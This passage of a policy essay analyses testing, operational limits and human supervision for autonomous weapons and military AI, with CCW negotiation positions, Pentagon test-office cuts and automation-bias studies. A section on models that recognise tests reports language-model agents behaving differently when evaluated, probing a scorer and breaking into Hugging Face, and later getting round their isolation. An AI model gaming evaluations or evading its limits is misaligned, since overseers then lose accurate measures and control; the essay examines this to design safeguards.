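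Simulation can't reveal the effect of anything its makers left out. This matters particularly for models that interpret images. If the same graphics software produced the training and test images, a high score may show only that the model has learned how that software draws trucks. Testers therefore have to repeat some simulated trials with real equipment. If the simulator predicts two errors in 100 flights and the real munition makes nine, the difference is too large to be chance, and the other simulated results are also suspect.

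At the September session, CCW delegates disagreed about whether their text should call for "realistic" simulations. The draft called for testing that included simulations but no longer described them as realistic, and Australia and Mexico wanted the word restored. Ukraine also supported realistic simulations and said they must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain doubted that simulations were always necessary, since a state might establish a weapon's performance by other means. In March, Stop Killer Robots had argued that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, and cannot reliably test more complex ones.

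The campaigners are right that complexity makes a system hard to test, but determinism is irrelevant. A trained image classifier is usually deterministic, in that the same image always produces the same output, yet it is very hard to test because nobody knows which images it will misclassify. A simple device that fails at random one time in 50 is not deterministic, but testers could measure its failure rate quite well in a few hundred trials.

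A drafter who could keep only one of the words "realistic" and "variable" in the description of test environments should choose "variable", because it does more to prevent sudden failures. A simulator could reproduce one sunny field perfectly and never reveal that a munition fails in snow. The speaker for Utrecht University objected that negotiators had deleted "variable", because the shorter wording would permit tests in a narrow range of surroundings. *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which the International Committee of the Red Cross published shortly before the session, treats testing in "realistic and variable" environments as essential to meaningful human control.

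### Models that recognise a test

The calculations above assume that a system behaves the same in a test as in use under the same conditions. This is reasonable for a small recognition model that steers a drone, but doubtful for agents built on large language models. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them to tell the two apart. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time. The figure for people was 92 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent.

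That model is now old, but newer evidence comes from actual behaviour. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 must have recognised that they were being tested, since they were trying to find out how the scorer worked.

A model that recognises a test may or may not behave differently in it. It might follow the rules more carefully because its training rewarded good behaviour in similar tests, or it might break them because it treats the exercise as fiction.

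Testers will underestimate an agent's failure rate if it behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in 2 percent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. The testers will see an average failure rate of 0.2 percent. They have a 55 percent chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials, whereas the chance would be only about 0.2 percent if the agent recognised no tests. More trials of the same kind would measure the 0.2 percent failure rate more precisely but would not reveal the 2 percent rate in real tasks.

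Testers can make it harder for an agent to recognise a test by building exercises from records of real staff work and removing obvious clues, such as invented unit names. They can also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour during a first period of real work, when a person checks every action. A large difference would reveal that the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, but a small one wouldn't rule this out, because the agent may also behave well when it detects close supervision.

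### American testing rules and their gaps

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic developmental and operational testing of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever purchasing route the armed forces use. It sets no pass mark, but testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected and that failures will be rare and limited. Scharre (2023) noted that the 2012 version had used the word "ensure", and called the new wording a softer requirement. The new wording is also more realistic, because no number of trials can ensure that a weapon will never fail. But "sufficient" needs to be defined numerically. The directive makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Without such thresholds, a programme office could treat either 30 or 300 failure-free trials as sufficient.

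The more detailed American guidance is good on image recognition but weak on agents. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in input can change their output. It recommends involving testers from the start of development and using mathematical proofs where possible, but leaves a fuller treatment of generative AI, which includes language models, to later editions. The operational test manual excludes both generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The guidebook on autonomous systems covers machines that act physically, but not decision aids.

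As a result, an agent that uses a language model to recommend strikes falls largely outside all three documents. It is also the kind of system most likely to recognise a test. The exclusions were meant to avoid prescribing methods before anyone knew whether they worked, which was sensible, but the Pentagon has deployed agents anyway. It issued another testing manual in March 2026, but that manual deals with cyber testing during development (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*).

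### The cuts at the operational test office

Congress created DOT&E's office in 1983, after scandals over badly tested weapons, including the M16 rifle in Vietnam. The armed services run their own operational tests, while the office approves test plans for major programmes and judges the results. Under Directive 3000.09, it also oversees standards for testing autonomous weapons, evaluates whether the weapons on its oversight list meet those standards, and decides what further testing weapons need after some later changes.

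On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) gives his reasons: an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The order also ended the office's contractor support within seven days, although the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days.

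Figures for the size of the cut differ. The Washington Times (2025) counted 82 civilians and 12 military staff before the order. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), put the number of authorised civilian posts at 126, according to a letter from members of the armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The higher number probably includes vacancies. The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes to 173. There were about two programmes per authorised civilian post before the cuts and nearly six afterwards.

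Former senior officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts might speed up the delivery of weapons but could remove critical independent oversight (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and were overseeing kinds of weapon they did not know well. They had also lost access to test data for about two months because a support contract was halted. The staff told GAO that the cuts made weapons more likely to reach soldiers with undocumented shortfalls.

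This evidence comes largely from people whose office lost most of its staff, and GAO's published summary does not name a weapon that failed because of the cuts. But according to the letter, the Pentagon had not produced an analysis justifying the cuts by May 2026, a year after the order. It is hard to see how the office could extend its AI manual to language models while each remaining official covers so many more programmes.

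The cuts matter most for weapons the services buy through the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for developing prototypes and fielding proven technology. The directive's testing rules still apply to these weapons, but in February 2026 only 15 of about 110 such efforts were on the office's oversight list. Staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. If an autonomous weapon is not on the list, the service that wants it may be the only body judging whether it was tested well enough.

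Outsiders can also see much less of the test results than before. By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. These reports had shown Congress and the public which major weapons had serious problems in testing. The letter asked the Pentagon to restore them and explain why it removed them.

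## Setting limits on where, how long and how often a system may act

Even careful testers will miss some conditions, and a system may meet one of them in its first battle. Operational limits restrict what a system may attack, where, for how long and how often. They work even if nobody knows why the system is failing, just as a household fuse cuts the current when it exceeds a set level, whatever the cause.

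Suppose *N* copies of a system share a fault, each makes *r* engagements a minute, and people need *t* minutes to stop them. Up to *N* × *r* × *t* engagements may then be wrong. Testing makes such a fault less likely, and limits reduce the damage if there is one.

The CCW's expert group concluded in 2023 that states should limit target types and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's December 2025 draft also covers the number of engagements, changes to the mission and ways of switching a weapon off. According to a United Nations transcript, the ICRC's representative pointed out in September 2026 that the draft does not prescribe a maximum area or time. A state could therefore choose very loose limits, as long as they let the people responsible anticipate and control the weapon's effects.

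States also disagree about whether they would have to apply every limit. At the same session, the ICRC argued that all the limits were necessary and already a minimum. Canada said they were not cumulative obligations, and Israel called them practical tools for particular circumstances.

### Targets, area and time

A commander who restricts a munition to two types of rocket launcher rules out many unwanted attacks. This helps when planning software has an incomplete objective, because the software cannot select a bridge that is not on the list, however well the bridge would score. It helps much less when a model mistakes one object for another. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which was a permitted type of target.

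Limiting the area a munition may search reduces the number of objects it can mistake for a target. Suppose there are three civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and the munition mistakes one in 1,000 for a launcher. If it searches a circle with a radius of five kilometres, it will encounter about 236 vehicles and make 0.24 mistakes on average. Doubling the radius quadruples the area, so it will encounter about 942 vehicles and make 0.94 mistakes on average. The commander can also restrict the search to terrain like that used in testing, but snow or enemy decoys can still make conditions differ from those in the tests.

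A time limit reduces the risk from conditions that change after launch. Fog may come in, or a road that was empty at noon may fill with people leaving work. The longer a system runs, the more outdated the commander's knowledge of the area becomes, and the further the system may drift if it learns during use. However, a fast system can still do a great deal of damage in a short time. At ten engagements a minute, it can carry out 200 in 20 minutes.

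China objected in September that limits on duration and area were too restrictive, and suggested keeping only the limit on target types. This would be a poor choice for preventing sudden failures, because a limit on target types works only if the weapon recognises its targets correctly. Limits on duration and area still work when recognition fails.

### Changes to the mission

Under the December draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters, including through machine learning during use, without human intervention. All the other limits depend on this one, because a limit on area, for example, is ineffective if the weapon can enlarge its own search area.

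*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the word "significantly" worried some participants in a January consultation. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, in den Bosch, explained on 3 September that his revised text used "material" throughout because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. But "material" is hardly more precise. The guard-post camera's slow drift might never count as material in any single week, so a better rule would measure the total change since a person last approved the settings.

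Israel wanted to prohibit only changes that would violate IHL. It argued that a system may lawfully update itself within limits set in advance, without a person intervening at the time. This is reasonable for a drone that climbs to avoid a storm. But Israel's proposed prohibition is too narrow to prevent the failures discussed here, because a change that leads a weapon to shoot down an ally by mistake would generally not violate IHL.

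Shortly before the group adopted its report, Turkey said it understood the relevant paragraph to allow autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person had authorised beforehand, according to a United Nations transcript. Navigation is usually harmless, but self-protection can include shooting. For example, a patrol robot's software could misclassify a warning shot as an attack and return fire in self-protection.

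A drafter could avoid much of this argument by listing what a weapon may change on its own and within what range. For example, a drone might be allowed to choose any route inside its area and any height between 100 and 500 metres. Any change to its targets, area, time limit or permission to return fire would need a person's approval.

The AI must also be unable to alter or bypass the limits. OpenAI's agents found a way around their isolation from one another in July 2026, so a limit written into software that an agent can alter may fail. On a weapon, a simple separate device could count the shots, keep the time and cut the firing circuit. For an agent on a logistics network, the database could block changes beyond a set number until a person approved them. The CCW draft would not require this because it covers only weapons.

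### A cap on engagements, and what it costs

Suppose an air-defence gun that can make ten engagements a minute starts to mistake friendly drones for enemy ones. If its supervisors need three minutes to notice the error and stop it, the gun can make 30 wrong engagements. A limit of five engagements per authorisation would stop it after 30 seconds and five wrong engagements.

This assumes that the supervisors find the error before they authorise another five. The cap also prevents correct engagements. Suppose the gun works perfectly, each engagement destroys one drone, and 30 enemy drones attack over three minutes. The number of engagements then depends on the cap and on how long the supervisors take to renew the authorisation:

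| Rule | Engagements in three minutes |
|---|---|
| No cap | 30 |
| Cap of 15, renewed after 20 seconds | 26 |
| Cap of 5, renewed after 20 seconds | 20 |
| Cap of 5, renewed only after a three-minute check | 5 |

These are the drones the gun destroys if it is working, or its wrong engagements if it is faulty and the supervisors renew the authorisation without noticing. The strictest rule limits a faulty gun to five mistakes, but it lets 25 of the 30 enemy drones through. A 20-second renewal lets fewer through, but it offers little protection against a faulty gun because supervisors who need three minutes to notice an error will probably approve the next five engagements too.

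The choice becomes easier if the pause helps people find the error. Much of the three minutes may pass before anybody suspects a problem. If the gun stops and displays what it has shot at, a supervisor might need only 30 seconds to check. A faulty gun would still make only five wrong engagements, while a working gun could destroy 15 drones in three minutes. That is only half of the attackers, so a base that expects a massed attack might need a much higher cap, more guns or a second line of defence.

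In September, Singapore raised a similar difficulty with a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Its representative cited air defence, where threats may arrive within seconds and a person could not intervene meaningfully. This is a good argument against a low cap for missile defence, but a weaker argument against one for a munition that spends 20 minutes looking for parked launchers. The cap could also depend on the surroundings. A warship alone at sea might need no cap on shots at incoming missiles, but there would be good reason to set one if the same ship were near a civilian air route.

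A cap on the number of engagements per authorisation helps when errors come in a long run, as they do after a system's performance suddenly collapses. It has almost no effect on isolated errors. A gun that is wrong in one engagement out of 100 will make about as many errors under five authorisations of 20 engagements each as under one authorisation of 100.

A cap on engagements also has to cover all copies of a system together. If 40 guns share the same fault and each has its own cap of five, they can make 200 wrong engagements before they all stop. Without any cap they could make 1,200 in three minutes, so the individual caps help, but 200 may still be a disaster. A commander could instead set a total for the whole force and divide it among the guns in advance, so that they don't need to communicate to keep count.

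Many loitering munitions carry a single warhead and destroy themselves when they attack, so capping each one at a single engagement changes nothing. The limits that matter are how many munitions a commander may launch under one authorisation and how long the army must wait for the results before it launches more.

By the September session, the chair's proposed text no longer mentioned the number of engagements. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted to restore it, while Denmark welcomed the deletion. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" already covered the number, but argued that capping the engagements allowed before reauthorisation was a practical way to keep results in line with the commander's intent. The shorter text still allows a cap, but a programme office that wants to avoid one could more easily argue that a limit on area or time is enough.

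### Switching weapons off, and the precedent of mines

Under the December draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A remote switch works only if somebody notices the problem and the radio link holds. A built-in timer works without either, but the weapon can go on making mistakes until the time runs out.

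Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which no person can abort the attack, though an autonomous weapon's onboard software may still be able to. A useful rule would therefore specify how late a stop command must still work, such as five seconds before impact, and testers could check whether it does. Relying on the onboard software alone would be unwise, since it may be the part that has failed.

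The CCW already has detailed rules of this kind for mines. Its Amended Protocol II entered into force on 3 December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. The protocol, reproduced in the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, covers several kinds of weapon, including remotely delivered mines, which artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter over an area. Like an autonomous weapon, a mine acts without a further human decision, and the person who laid it may be far away when it explodes.

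The Technical Annex sets two standards for remotely delivered anti-personnel mines:

- no more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days;
- each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one activated mine in 1,000 still functions as a mine after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may fail to destroy themselves in the first month, but no more than ten may still work after four months. If 1,000 do fail, the back-up may fail in only ten of them, or 1 percent.

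The multiplication is valid only if the two mechanisms fail independently. The protocol encourages this by defining self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of an essential component, such as a battery. A mine with a flat battery stops working without any command or working timer. A software clock can fail in every copy at once, as happened when F-22s lost their computers at the International Date Line, so an autonomous weapon's back-up should also depend on something physical.

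Negotiators could write a similar standard for autonomous weapons, for example that no more than one munition in 1,000 can still attack ten minutes after its authorised time ends. This would be much easier to test than target recognition, because camouflage and decoys don't affect a timer. By the rule of three, about 3,000 trials without a failure would support the claim that the munitions meet the standard with 95 percent confidence, and testers could run many of these trials on a bench without destroying a munition.

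The mine rules also show how such standards can be weakened. They cover how mines are designed and built, so they don't guarantee the failure rate in an actual minefield. States could postpone compliance for up to nine years for mines made before the protocol entered into force. For remotely delivered mines other than anti-personnel mines, such as anti-vehicle mines, the protocol sets no failure rate and requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation only "to the extent feasible".

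The protocol has an exception worth copying. An army may use anti-personnel mines without these mechanisms if it lays them on site rather than scattering them, marks and fences the area, monitors it to keep civilians out, and clears the mines before leaving. Strict control over a place can thus substitute for a limit on time. Similarly, a sentry weapon inside a fenced and guarded base could have a longer time limit than a munition that flies over villages.

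### Circuit breakers when the enemy does not pause

After the 2010 flash crash, American regulators revised the market-wide rules for halting share trading. If the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13 percent, and at 20 percent it stops for the rest of the day. Trading halted at the first threshold on four days in March 2020. These rules work because the exchanges fix the thresholds in advance, everybody can see the index, and the halt applies to both buyers and sellers.

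A badly designed circuit breaker can make a crisis worse. In January 2016 China introduced rules that halted stock trading when the market fell by 5 percent and by 7 percent. The two thresholds were so close together that traders seem to have rushed to sell before the market shut, and the authorities suspended the system within a week.

No one can halt two armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading, but one side can sometimes end an escalation alone. Suppose each side's patrol robots fire two shots for every shot they receive. One accidental shot leads to two, then four, then eight. If one side instead programs its robots to fire an average of only 0.4 shots for each one they receive, while the other side's still fire two, each full round of return fire multiplies the number of shots by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the fighting dies out. If the restrained side fired the accidental shot, it fires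 an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 shots in total and receives ten.

Restraint therefore puts the restrained side at a disadvantage, because it receives twice as many shots as it fires. Restraint also works only if the other side is firing in response. An enemy that has decided to attack will keep shooting however few shots it receives, and a pause may help it advance.

A military circuit breaker should therefore restrict a force's weapons without switching them all off. It might stop attacks on enemy launch sites but let a base keep shooting at missiles that are about to hit it. Possible triggers include a rate of fire far above what planners expected, repeated disagreement between two kinds of sensor, or the loss of several friendly aircraft. The enemy would try to discover the triggers and set them off with decoys, so the force would have to keep them secret and test them against a team playing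 the enemy. Secrecy makes it harder for other states to know that the safeguard exists, which is a disadvantage in a crisis.

### What the ICRC would prohibit

Limits on use are based on the assumption that a weapon is acceptable if people use it carefully. The ICRC thinks some autonomous weapons should not be used at all, and that states should use the rest only against certain objects.

The ICRC supports the draft's ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Its working paper describes this rule as an application of the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. According to a United Nations transcript, the United States objected in September that the paragraph was unclear and duplicated another one, and said it did not want a new prohibition for something existing rules already covered. The two positions are closer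 than they look, since both treat the underlying law as old. Stating the rule separately has the advantage that a reviewer would have to ask specifically about predictability. The American complaint about clarity is fair, though, because a loitering munition may be predictable in farmland and unpredictable in a town, so in practice the ban would prohibit most such weapons only in some places.

The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Its proposed wording covers weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the same phrase Amended Protocol II uses to define anti-personnel mines, and weapons whose target profile represents a person in some other way. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of IHL violations, because they might attack civilians, or soldiers who are wounded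 or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would use them.

A soldier stops being a lawful target the moment he drops his rifle and raises his hands, but the camera image may hardly change. It is difficult for a trained model to give the opposite output in response to such a small difference in input. Tanks are easier because they usually remain lawful targets for as long as they look like tanks, although a tank crew can surrender.

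This ban would put an army at a considerable disadvantage. Infantry do much of the fighting in most wars, and soldiers at a small outpost might want guns that shoot at attackers at night without waiting for a tired guard. The army could still use sensors that detect people and guns that aim at them, provided that a person chose each target. The disadvantage would therefore be greatest where attackers outnumber the people available to choose targets.

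The ICRC's third proposal would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Other objects become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A weapon that recognises buses by their shape cannot distinguish one carrying soldiers from one carrying civilians. The December draft contained a restriction to "military objects", but negotiators had removed it by the time of the ICRC's August 2026 paper.

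This restriction would have prohibited sending an autonomous drone to search for fuel tanks at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Such tanks might become a military objective if an army refuelled there, but they are not military by nature. The restriction would also stop an army from using autonomous weapons to search for the pick-up trucks on which many armed groups mount machine guns. People would have to select each truck as a target, which would be slow but reasonable, because many civilians drive the same model.

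Restricting weapons to attacking military objects would do little to protect an army from its own weapons. Both sides in Ukraine use the T-72 tank, so a munition could comply with the restriction and still destroy a friendly tank. The restriction also would not stop a faulty model from mistaking a tractor for a tank.

### Jammed links and unrestrained enemies

Armies want autonomous weapons partly because jamming cuts radio links. An onboard clock or shot counter can still enforce a limit when the link is lost, but jamming can block a stop command or a request for another five engagements. China observed in September that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection, and suggested building deactivation in during development. But an enemy could then disable those weapons by jamming them, so an army may prefer to let a munition finish a short, limited mission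 without a link.

Area limits are more vulnerable because many weapons find their position from satellite signals, which an enemy can jam or falsify. A time limit is a crude back-up. A munition that flies at 100 kilometres an hour for 20 minutes can travel no more than about 33 kilometres, ignoring wind, even if it cannot determine its position.

A harder problem is that an army whose systems must stop after every five engagements may lose more soldiers and equipment against an enemy whose systems have no such limit. Inspectors can't easily see a cap from outside, and an enemy could remove it with a software update on the first day of a war, so a treaty that relied on equal caps would be hard to enforce.

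But an army also has selfish reasons to limit its weapons. The Patriot air-defence system has killed allied aircrew, and a faulty munition may hit the troops who launched it, whatever the enemy does. Limits on area and time often barely reduce a weapon's usefulness, because a commander usually knows roughly where the targets are, and a small drone's battery will run out anyway. The objection to limits is much more convincing for a low cap on engagements during a massed attack.

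Commanders will sometimes need to raise a cap, and a rule that forbids this will probably not last beyond the first serious attack. It would be more realistic to decide before the war who may raise it, by how much and for how long. The higher cap should expire automatically, so that an exception made during one night's attack doesn't stay in force for the rest of the war.

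## Making human supervision effective

Limits on an AI system keep working when nobody is supervising it, but people still have to set those limits, decide when to raise them, and stop the system if it goes wrong while staying within them. How well people can do this depends on the job the military gives them and on how much time, information and freedom they have to do it.

### Approving, monitoring and setting the mission

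Militaries can arrange supervision in three ways. A person may approve each attack (a human "in the loop"). A person may monitor a system that attacks on its own and be able to stop it (a human "on the loop"). Or a person may choose the targets, area and time before launch and then leave the system alone. The most important difference is that if the person does nothing once the system is running, it cannot attack under the first arrangement but can under the other two.

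| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each attack | No attack | Patriot in semi-automatic mode |
| Monitoring with a veto | The attack goes ahead | Patriot in automatic mode |
| Setting the mission | The attack goes ahead, and nobody can stop it | Loitering munition searching without a radio link |

Suppose an operator supervises 20 drones. Each gives 30 seconds' notice and then attacks unless she stops it, and she needs ten seconds to check a target. She can check every target if three drones find one at the same moment, but if five do, two attacks go ahead unchecked. If the drones had needed her approval, those two would have waited, and perhaps lost their targets. Her supervision can therefore also fail suddenly, once four or more alerts arrive together, and a trial on a quiet day would not reveal this.

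### What a supervisor needs

A NATO research team identified six dimensions of human control, which Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, set out for military AI in general. The person needs free choice among the available actions, the ability to change what the system does, time to do so, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. All six are matters of degree. A drafter could turn them into five conditions that an inspector can check:

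- **Time.** The supervisor can look, decide and give an order that still takes effect.
- **Information.** She sees the original image, its age and the surroundings, as well as the system's conclusion. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little more than an icon.
- **Understanding.** She knows where the system tends to fail, for example that testers tried it only on farmland.
- **Authority.** She can refuse an attack without first getting permission from somebody who may be asleep.
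- **No penalty.** Refusing does not damage her career.

A supervisor needs all five. An officer who has half an hour but sees only an icon has too little information to use that time well.

The NATO dimensions include freedom of choice but not what happens to people who exercise it. Suppose most officers in a unit approve 98 percent of proposed targets and one approves 85 percent. A commander who ranks them by output will think she is slow, although she may be the only one checking. It would be better to have someone re-examine the targets she refused before judging her.

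Operators who are asked to confirm too often can also start doing so out of habit. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) gives the example of a medical machine that often stopped with a poorly explained error message and asked its operator to press P to proceed. The operators got used to restarting it dozens or hundreds of times a day. When real malfunctions occurred, they pressed P as usual, and one unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

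*Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025), which draws on a project involving 47 experts, warns against reducing human decisions to "a veto or nominal approval". This is good advice for choosing targets at a headquarters, but it is too strict for missile defence, where a person may only have time for a veto.

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Segye Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper. The figure doesn't show how many of those targets the forces attacked, or whether the chatbot found new targets or sorted ones that analysts already knew about.

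The evidence about the wider system is better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that US Central Command relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The system brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

If *k* reviewers are on duty throughout a period of length *T* and share *N* targets equally, each target gets *kT*/*N* of one person's time. For 1,000 targets in 24 hours:

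| Reviewers on duty | Time per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 5 | 7 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes |

Twenty is a realistic size for such a team. Before 2026, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. But if a team of 20 covers the full day in two 12-hour shifts, only ten people are on duty at a time, so each target gets 14 minutes.

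These figures are not an estimate of what happened in Iran. In a planned campaign, staff may have weeks to review fixed targets such as air bases before the first strike. The figures matter most for targets that appear after the fighting starts.

IHL sets no minimum number of minutes, but attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. A reviewer therefore has to answer several questions:

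1. Is the object what the system says it is, and is it at these coordinates?
2. Is it a military objective now, or only when somebody took the picture?
3. How much harm to civilians is likely, and would it be excessive compared with the military advantage?
4. Could another weapon, time of day or equally useful target reduce that harm?
5. Has anything changed since the approval that means the attack must stop?

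Suppose this takes 20 minutes for an ordinary target. A thousand targets a day then need 20,000 minutes of work, which 14 people on duty around the clock could manage. If one target in ten is a hard case that takes two hours, such as a warehouse next to a clinic, the total rises to 30,000 minutes, which is more than the 28,800 that 20 people could provide.

When software proposes targets faster than people can review them, either the reviewers hurry or attacks are delayed. A rule could settle this in advance by setting a minimum review time. At 20 minutes per target, five reviewers on duty around the clock could approve at most 360 targets a day, however many the software proposed. This would work much like a cap on engagements, except that an army could raise it by training more reviewers.

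Software can also save reviewers time. Early in the war, a strike hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children, according to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Several targeting experts hoped that more automation could help prevent targeting mistakes, for example by comparing targets with public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to check.

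It is not clear that AI chose the school. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, a paper for the think tank cep, write that it appears increasingly certain that Anthropic's Claude chose it as part of Maven. But the headline of one of the two articles they cite begins "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing", which suggests that the matter is not settled.

### Experiments on automation bias

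Even a reviewer with plenty of time may simply agree with the machine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested how readily people do this, using a sample of about 9,000 adults in nine countries.

Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was correct.

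People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time when the advice came from an AI. The figure rose to 25 percent for people with somewhat more and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore make soldiers more inclined to follow a machine. However, these percentages include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure how readily people defer to an AI rather than how often it misleads them.

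In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, against 9.0 percent for the comparison group. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 percent.

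This is encouraging, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The adjusted estimates account for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. The two groups also took part three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training made the difference but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

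Cadets reportedly rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of trials, almost the same rate as the public. I would treat this figure with caution.

The paper describes a comparison limited to trials in which the AI's advice contradicted a participant's first answer. But the cadets' 516 trials are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519). The count therefore seems to include trials in which cadets kept their answer because the AI agreed with it.

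Cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of trials) than as still undergoing testing (4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right, because chance decided which advice was correct. Soldiers may likewise trust a real system labelled as tested, even if the tests took place in a different season or country.

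The participants also gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, an advantage that many reviewers lack. An officer reviewing a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first and may find it harder to disagree. An army could copy the experiment by hiding the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, although this would take some of the 20 minutes. The experiment did not test what happens when a system fails to raise an alarm, such as when it overlooks a school.

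Better software may not solve the problem, because it gives people more reason to stop checking. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a program gets 10 percent of its targets wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of the mistakes, so 2 percent of all targets are mistakes that get through. A new version gets only 2 percent wrong, but reviewers trust it more and catch just 20 percent of the mistakes, so 1.6 percent get through. The number of wrong attacks falls by only 20 percent, even though the software makes 80 percent fewer mistakes.

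### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

An organisation's habits also affect how its people treat a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from Georgetown University's CSET, compares the Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air defence system. Both can identify threats and launch missiles without human input, and their operating modes are nearly the same.

The US Army and Navy used their automated air-defence systems, Patriot and Aegis, very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, and critics said that crews trained through rote drills instead of practising judgement. The Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying each radar track, which they could do manually even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be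 malfunctioning.

In 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to CSET, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack.

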